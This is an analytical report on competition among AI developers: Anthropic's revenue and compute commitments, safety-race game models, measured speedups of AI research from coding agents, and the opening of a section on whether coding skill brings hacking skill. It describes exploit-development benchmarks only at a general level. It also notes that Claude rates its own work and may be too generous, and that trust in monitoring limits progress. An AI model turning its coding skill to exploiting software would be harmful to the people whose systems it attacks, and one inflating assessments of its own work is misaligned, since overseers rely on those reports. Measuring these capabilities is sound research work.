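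Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47 per cent from the second quarter, when revenue had risen 144 per cent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice, and it also booked $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. By the end of October, its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

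None of these figures isolates coding. The prospectus divides revenue into usage fees and subscriptions, and customers may pay either way to write software. The best available figure is from February 2026, when Claude Code had a run rate of just over $2.5 billion, about 18 per cent of the company's total of just over $14 billion. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, gives the same $2.5 billion for Claude Code and puts its share of enterprise coding at 54 per cent.

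Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is probably higher than 18 per cent, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' coding tools, and Anthropic's income from those tools does not count as Claude Code revenue. AI Tool Briefing mentions reports from the spring that put Claude Code alone at 50 to 60 per cent, but it does not identify who made them. These figures show that coding is a large part of Anthropic's business, but they are too uncertain to show much more.

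There seems to be no public figure for OpenAI. The Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026) wrote in August, in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, that OpenAI got more than 65 per cent of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, while Anthropic got 75 to 85 per cent from businesses that connect their software to its models. OpenAI therefore probably depends less on coding than Anthropic does. This gives OpenAI a reason to cut its prices for coding, because a price war there would hurt Anthropic more.

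### Customers who can leave and bills that stay

Much of Anthropic's revenue could disappear quickly. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Herrera and Kahn (2026) point out that many customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whatever its customers do. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it earned in the next three months.

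It is less clear whether customers would leave. PitchBook argues that they are more firmly attached than their contracts suggest, because they have built Claude Code into their automated systems for testing and releasing software and their procedures for following regulations. If so, a rival could overtake Anthropic on a benchmark within a year and still fail to win its customers. The retention figure in the prospectus supports PitchBook so far, as business customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had spent a year earlier. But almost everyone was buying more AI that year, so some customers could have been giving a growing share of their work to rivals while also spending more with Anthropic.

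The third-quarter slowdown gives some support to the opposite view. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, places it after a period in which users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model does a task for about 40 per cent less than Opus 5. For a company that charges by usage, such a saving lowers revenue unless customers give the agent more work. Kahn's *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that competition on price could "adversely affect our ability to achieve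 or sustain profitability". Kahn also cites reporting that OpenAI is already winning customers by charging less.

The bills are very large. Kahn added up the computing deals in the prospectus and reached as much as $808 billion:

| Supplier | Commitment, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 121 |
| Google | 115 |
| Amazon | 110 |
| Microsoft | 45 |
| Nscale | 45 |
| Lambda | 41 |
| Further commitments | 125 to 150 |
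| Chips from Broadcom (leased) and AMD | 181 |

The total is uncertain because the deals run over different periods and Anthropic can cancel some of them. Another Fortune article, published a day earlier, gave a figure of up to $750 billion. The company's own later totals, which include a little spending on other things, were $895.4 billion at the start of November and $900.9 billion about a week later. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the latest total by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion in October. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover roughly nine months of such spending.

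When a developer's costs are fixed, losing even a small share of its customers can erase its profit. Suppose a developer has sales of $120 billion and costs of $110 billion that it cannot reduce. If a rival with a better model takes a tenth of those sales, revenue falls to $108 billion and a $10 billion profit becomes a $2 billion loss. Managers in that position have a strong reason to release the next model quickly.

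This supports the developers' claim that they are under pressure, but it also supports the critics, because Anthropic chose to sign the contracts. The company's commercial explanation is that demand exceeds its computing power and that long contracts cost much less than short ones. Ordinary shareholders cannot force it to put profit first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company must by law balance its shareholders' interests against the public benefit named in its charter, and a vehicle owned by its seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If the company hurries, it does so more because of its costs, its rivals and its founders' own plans than because of orders from investors.

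### Cheaper models and rival tools

Competitors have challenged this business in several ways. DevOps.com reported in December that SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, had bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build. A developer that owns a coding tool can offer users its own model first. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

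A stronger coding model can save customers money despite its higher price, because programmers have to clean up after failures. Suppose an attempt costs $5 with a stronger model that fails 15% of the time, and 50 cents with a cheaper one that fails 35% of the time. If each failure takes an hour of a programmer's time, worth $75, a task costs on average 5 + 0.15 × 75 = $16.25 with the stronger model and 0.50 + 0.35 × 75 = $26.75 with the cheaper one. The stronger model is the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $22.50. The cheaper one is better for small jobs where a test can catch failures in seconds. High wages help explain why customers pay so much for the best agent, and why a developer would spend heavily to be the one selling it.

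Competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models adds to the pressure. In November 2026 The Record described a report in which two US House committee chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Business customers had been complaining about the cost of Claude for months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses switch to cheaper models "existential". It also cites a consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. PitchBook counters that open-weight models can come close on benchmarks without providing the software and support that large companies want with a model.

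Leading developers have so far responded to cheap models by spending more on coding, since only a clear lead justifies a high price. They could instead spend less, since cheap models reduce what they can charge.

### The race to the precipice

Competition of this kind may also affect how careful developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. In the model, caution slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how cautious the winner is.

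Each of n teams has a skill, c, drawn at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. With e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with caution. If µ = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest skill to the highest. If µ is larger, dropping precautions helps less than that increase in skill.

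If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both begin with complete safety, and neither knows its own skill or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and since a win is almost certain to be safe, the team gains about 0.01. It loses 0.005, because the extra 0.01 risk applies to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team lowers its safety too, and both keep lowering it.

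The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. Another cut of 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01, but a win is worth only 0.5 at that level, so the gain is 0.005, the same as the expected loss from the added risk of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. The winner causes a disaster half the time, although both teams would have preferred complete safety. With n teams, balancing gain and loss in the same way gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

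The outcome changes when teams know each other's skill. Suppose team A has a skill of 0.7 and team B a skill of 0.4. If each knows only its own skill, in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half its skill, which is 0.35 for A and 0.2 for B. A wins with a score of 0.35 to B's 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 65 per cent. If both know both skills, A limits its safety level to what its lead allows. At a safety level of 0.3, A scores 0.4. B could match that only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain and gain B nothing. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent.

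In Armstrong and colleagues' general formulas, x is a team's own skill, Δ is the gap between the two most skilled teams, and K is en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | µ/(en), at most 1 | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | x/K, at most 1 | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)K] if µ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everybody's | Δ/e, at most 1 | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

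Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster, averaged over all the skills that the teams might have:

| Race | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone knows everything, this is because a larger field leaves a smaller gap between the best team and the next. The one exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only unskilled teams cut corners and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to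 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nobody's skill, including their own. Whether it is worse to know only one's own skill or everybody's depends on the other numbers in the model, as the last two rows of the table show. Although the result seems to favour secrecy, they warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related objection, that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

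In the race model, rivalry leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates each team's expected value when all skills are known. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, that value is one sixth. If both could commit to complete safety and each still won half the time, it would be one half.

### A race in which several runners earn money

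The model assumes one finish and one winner. The market for coding agents has so far had neither, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others all sell their models at the same time, and a developer that loses the lead can regain it within months. Developers behind the leader still earn money, which corresponds to lower enmity (e) in the model. A developer that keeps half the value when a rival succeeds has an e of 0.5. If two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger completely in the model.

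The companies also benefit from one another's success. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all compete with Anthropic in AI and also sell it computing power. A supplier with a contract worth more than $100 billion has good reason to want its customer to stay in business. 华尔街见闻 reports that about 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

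Other features of the market make it more like the race. Fixed bills make falling behind more expensive, as the example of the lost tenth of sales showed. Developers also know a good deal about one another, because they can buy and test each other's released models, though not unreleased ones. That puts them closer to the case in which all skills are known, where lower enmity helps much less, reducing the risk from 67 to 42 per cent rather than to zero.

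Most importantly, developers may believe that the race will end with a winner. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. If leaders think that the first company to succeed will keep its lead for good, they may act as if e were close to 1 even while several companies are making money. The coding market then funds the race and does little to make it less intense. The belief is enough to produce this behaviour, although the model cannot be used to test whether it is true.

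The model is probably wrong in two other ways. It assumes that all caution slows a developer down, but customers will pay for some kinds, such as an agent that doesn't delete their files. OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in is closer to what Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind, because it protected outsiders and delayed the company. The model also counts only the winner's mistakes, although a developer in third place can release a dangerous AI system too. This omission matters because the weakest teams take the fewest precautions when teams know only their own skill. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could not win a race today, so in the model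 they would do no harm.

Later models include income earned during development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams complete a series of development steps and choose at each one whether to take safety precautions, which make development slower and more expensive. In the basic version, a team that skips precautions bears the risk of an accident itself. The paper therefore treats when teams will be reckless and when recklessness harms society as separate questions that may have different answers.

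*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share the market's income in proportion to their speed. If a team is found to have skipped precautions, customers buy nothing from it. Suppose the market brings in 10 per step, safety costs a team 1, and a reckless team moves 1.5 times as fast. Two safe teams earn 10/2 − 1 = 4 each. If one drops its precautions and isn't found out, it takes 60 per cent of the market and earns 6. But if the chance of being found out is p, its expected income is 6 × (1 − p), which is less than 4 once p is above one third. Above that threshold, and leaving aside any prize for finishing first, a careful team has no reason to turn reckless while its rival stays careful. *Racing to the Precipice* lacks this deterrent because nobody in its model buys anything before the race ends.

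This works only if buyers care about the exposed fault. Customers have reason to drop a coding agent that damages their own software, but less reason to drop one that a stranger uses to attack a hospital, because that harm is an externality: it falls on someone else.

People who play such games behave roughly as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The paper concludes that competition shaped these choices, and that the players' general taste for risk does not fully explain them. Participants in a simplified game have no customers, lawyers or reputation to protect, so the result is only weak evidence about companies. If companies do behave the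 same way, the developers trying to catch up deserve the closest attention, and they may become less careful as the leader pulls further ahead.

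## How far automated coding speeds up AI research

Developers also use their own coding agents. Anthropic's engineers write most of their code with Claude and OpenAI's researchers work with Codex, so a better agent may bring the next model sooner. Suppose a developer takes twelve months to build each new model. If agents let it work one and a half times as fast, the next model takes eight months, and a rival without agents falls four months behind. If that model is also a better agent, the one after it takes even less time.

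In practice, a developer's rivals have agents too, because the leading developers sell theirs. A developer's edge comes from models that only its own staff can use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than its best Mythos model and that it did not plan to release. A developer earns nothing from selling such a model but can still use it to help build the next one.

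How much this matters depends on how much faster the research goes, and most of the numbers come from the companies themselves.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that the company merged, or added to the shared code that its products and research run on. The share was a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The May figure is slightly cautious, because Anthropic cannot trace every line to its author and other programs generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Infobae reported in October that Anthropic's prospectus puts the share for September at more than 90 per cent.

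The share of code written by AI does not measure how much more work gets done. Agents could write 90 per cent of the code with no gain in productivity if engineers spent all the time they saved correcting it. Anthropic therefore also counts lines of code per person. That number hardly changed through 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae reported that the number for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

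In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people may have answered without thinking much about what to leave out.

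The main thing to leave out when estimating the speedup is work that developers would not have done without AI. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do this for four years, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

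Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Code that trains frontier models has far less room for improvement because experts have already spent years tuning it.

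In that exercise, people set the goal and a program measures the result. Anthropic's April project on weak supervisors left more to the agents. People set the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two people.

#### Choosing the next step

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic reviewed sessions in which its researchers had used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons.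 Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

The test used moments at which Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it does not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 other moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent. If a researcher's day held equal numbers of both kinds, a model that won 64 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second would win about 42 per cent overall, but nobody knows the real mix. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is more informative than either number, because the moments stayed the same.

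In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the broadest of the company's estimates, that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads the work under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also judges the next-step test and whether coding sessions succeed. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. If Claude is too generous to work that resembles its own, all of these figures are too high, though a constant bias would affect the trends less.

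### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a public goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, it announced that it had one. By this it meant a system that handles well-defined tasks of up to a few days while people direct the work. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

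Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own work, since it set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements. The definition is also modest, because an intern doesn't have to do difficult parts of a researcher's job such as working out which tasks to define.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day people worked. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the people's. Kahn's article presents the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI counts running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end still count as a full day.

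At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about a programmer's salary. OpenAI's own costs are lower, but it could have sold some of that computing, so the spending is a fair sign that it finds the agents useful.

Researchers still have to steer agents. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI had an agent classify the outcomes and left out those the agent could not determine. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the work researchers gave to agents.

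Some of the clearest benefits are mundane. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since it began counting in January 2025.

### Amdahl's law and the work that stays slow

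None of these figures measures the speed of research as a whole. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the steps that have not become faster limit the total gain, so large gains on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall.

Suppose a research project takes 90 days of writing code and running experiments and 10 days of deciding what to try. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, that work takes 9 days. The decisions still take 10, so the project takes 19 days instead of 100, about 5.3 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/[(1 − p) + p/s] times as fast. The table gives some other cases.

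| Share of work that agents speed up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, making them faster helps little unless they also take over more of the work. If the 26 per cent of research and development that Claude led in August had taken no time, and Claude had helped with nothing else, Anthropic would have worked only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast as without Claude. Claude does help with the rest, so the actual speedup should be higher, but automating a quarter of the work is far from enough to transform the pace by itself.

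Anthropic's staff already cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

#### Judgement

People still contribute mostly judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, expect the need for this judgement to slow research less than people think. They argue that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this. They estimate that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5 per cent, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating the rest to 20 times.

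The 5 per cent may grow, though, because people have more to judge as more results come in. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing part of its researchers' effort. Code that passes an automatic check may still not be good enough to use. In a March 2026 study in its *Notes* series, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked at repairs that agents had made to open-source software. All of them passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

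Safety also requires judgement. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring of the models. A company that cannot tell whether an agent has done what it was told must either check the work by hand or accept the risk that it hasn't.

#### Computing power

Agents can prepare experiments much faster than a developer can buy chips to run them. If an agent designs ten experiments in a day and each needs the whole cluster for a day, nine have to wait. Experiments were already the main use of research computing before agents became capable. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

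Better researchers can partly make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning from small models what will work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labor can replace chips, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not slow automated research much. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, chips could remain the bottleneck however capable the agents become. There is too little data to tell which of these cases is right.

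### What METR finds

In the first half of 2025, researchers at METR, outside the AI companies, tried to measure the gain by giving experienced open-source developers tasks and randomly choosing which ones they could do with AI tools. The developers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the developers' error of about 40 percentage points is still relevant because most newer figures rely on people's own impressions.

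METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Returning developers worked about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster. But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment understated the benefit, and METR lost its best method of measuring it.

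METR then surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two weeks, but the display adds little value if she would never have spent two weeks on it and the project would have been fine without it. The median respondent said that AI made tasks 3 times faster. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 (METR, 2026).

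Even these figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to review the published work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to reply.

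METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were also thinking of something closer to speed when they estimated a fourfold gain. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier internal survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, as too small and poorly framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic was paying too little attention to the chance that research would speed up a lot well before AI could do all of it.

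#### From lines of code to the pace of research

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's eightfold rise in code makes its researchers. Kwa works at METR, and not all of his colleagues there agree with him. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps only with that half. In a standard economic formula, a researcher's output is then the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

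Kwa then accounts for agents probably speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would fall to about 2 if agents also write nearly twice as many lines of code as people for the same job, as METR's first experiment suggests they may. His central estimate is about 2.5.

That is the gain for one researcher. A company's pace of research also depends on its computing power. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is researchers' productivity to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers become 2.5 times as productive and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. Tripling computing power, which Kwa says happens every year, raises the pace by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. So one year's growth in computing power would contribute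 about as much as coding agents had contributed in total by the middle of 2026.

Anthropic's view fits this fairly well. Its August risk report said that Claude had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has not published its method and may have counted differently. Still, the most believable speedup for that summer is between 1.5 and 2 times. That would cut the twelve-month generation to between six and eight months, which is enough to decide who leads if only one company has the speedup.

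The later figure of 45 times as much code is much harder to use, because Kwa's estimate then depends heavily on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. At eight times, his formulas give about 2.75 if it mostly can't and 2.9 if it mostly can. At 45 times, they give 3.7 and 12. Either Anthropic's researchers became far more productive in a few months, or much of the new code is worth very little, and we can't tell which from the number of lines.

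### Does the feedback grow or fade?

A faster pace today does not guarantee that the pace will keep rising. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

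Cunningham and colleagues examine what would happen if a developer stopped adding people and chips and relied only on its AI getting better. If each improvement in AI helps research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further improvements, progress keeps accelerating, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it helps less than that, progress slows.

Their estimate of where the boundary lies uses three numbers:

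- **The return to research.** In recent years developers have tripled their research effort annually, counting both people and chips. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled annually too, meaning that they need a third as much computing each year to train an equally good model.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests.
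- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much more research a developer gets done for each extra point, and it is the number that nobody has measured properly.

For efficiency to keep tripling every year without new people or chips, those seven points must triple the research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the boundary if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

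Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave little or no benefit then and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll as the benefit now. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 3, and progress would slow without more people and chips. Anthropic's staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the boundary.

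If the real gain was only twofold, it comes to just over 4 per cent per point. The boundary is also uncertain. A more recent estimate, which covers the whole process of making a model, puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the boundary drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent from Anthropic's poll. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, developers get less from each unit of it, and the boundary is higher than 15 per cent.

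The calculation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but the most careful estimates put the gain to date below the level that would require. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the period since February 2025 would miss a rise in the last few months.

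Falling short of the boundary would not make progress slow. Developers plan to add staff and chips, and revenue from better models pays for more of both. This wider feedback loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, as long as there is enough money and electricity. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

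#### Spurts and narrow gains

Amdahl's law also applies to the improvements themselves. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by 45 per cent, and even making it free would reduce the total by only half. Progress would be fast at first, then level off until agents learned to improve the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

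Getting the full benefit of better algorithms may also require more computing power. Past improvements have helped large models more than small ones, by one estimate 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale compared with 1.5-fold at a small scale. If this pattern holds generally, agents could find new methods that a developer can't fully use until it has built more data centres. But the pattern might only reflect what developers chose to look for, since those with fast-growing clusters had good reason to seek methods that suit large models.

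Forecasts differ. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to make a better version of itself when asked. In August 2025, METR had put a related question to experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked how likely it was that effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster said 8 per cent. METR's forecasts predate the strongest coding agents, and Clark's company benefits if investors believe him.

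Cunningham and colleagues think any acceleration will probably be narrow at first. Agents would improve quickly at tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing software, doing mathematics and tuning training code, but their research taste and their ability to do most other work would improve more slowly. The wider economy might change little for a while, even as the models became much better at working with code.

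## Whether skill at hacking comes with skill at coding

If models get better at hacking simply by getting better at coding, every company that competes on coding agents is also building better tools for attackers, even if it doesn't intend to. If hacking skill comes mostly from separate training on security tasks, developers have more control over how dangerous their models become.

### What repairing and attacking have in common

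An attacker looking for a way into a program does the same work as a programmer trying to explain a crash. Suppose a photo program sets aside memory for a picture according to the size written at the start of the file. If that size is false, the program may write past the end of that memory and crash. Both the programmer and the attacker must find the few lines responsible in a large program that somebody else wrote, and work out what those lines assume. They then predict which files will break the assumption, try one and read the error.

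After that, the programmer only has to add a line that checks the size, but the attacker has to turn the crash into a working exploit. This takes specialised knowledge that few programmers have, and persistence, since an exploit may need many steps that each depend on the one before. Coding agents also need persistence for jobs such as moving a large program to a new language.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long task. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and cannot retry will complete 32 steps in a row about 3 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it will succeed about 52 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry, so their chances are better, but this effect helps explain how a modest general improvement can look like a large jump in hacking skill.

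### Attack tests that a program can mark

Checking whether an attack worked is as easy as checking whether a repair worked. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format for security contests, the organisers hide a secret piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable system. Anyone who produces the flag has broken in, and a program can confirm this by comparing the submitted text with the flag. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes checkable coding environments as conceptually close to exploit development, because in both an agent works with debuggers, sandboxes and automatic checks.

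A program can also give partial credit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExploitBench does this for 41 since-repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Its scoring program, which needs no person or AI model to judge the result, checks for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. It compares the result with what happens on the repaired version, and replays the more advanced exploits under changed conditions so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

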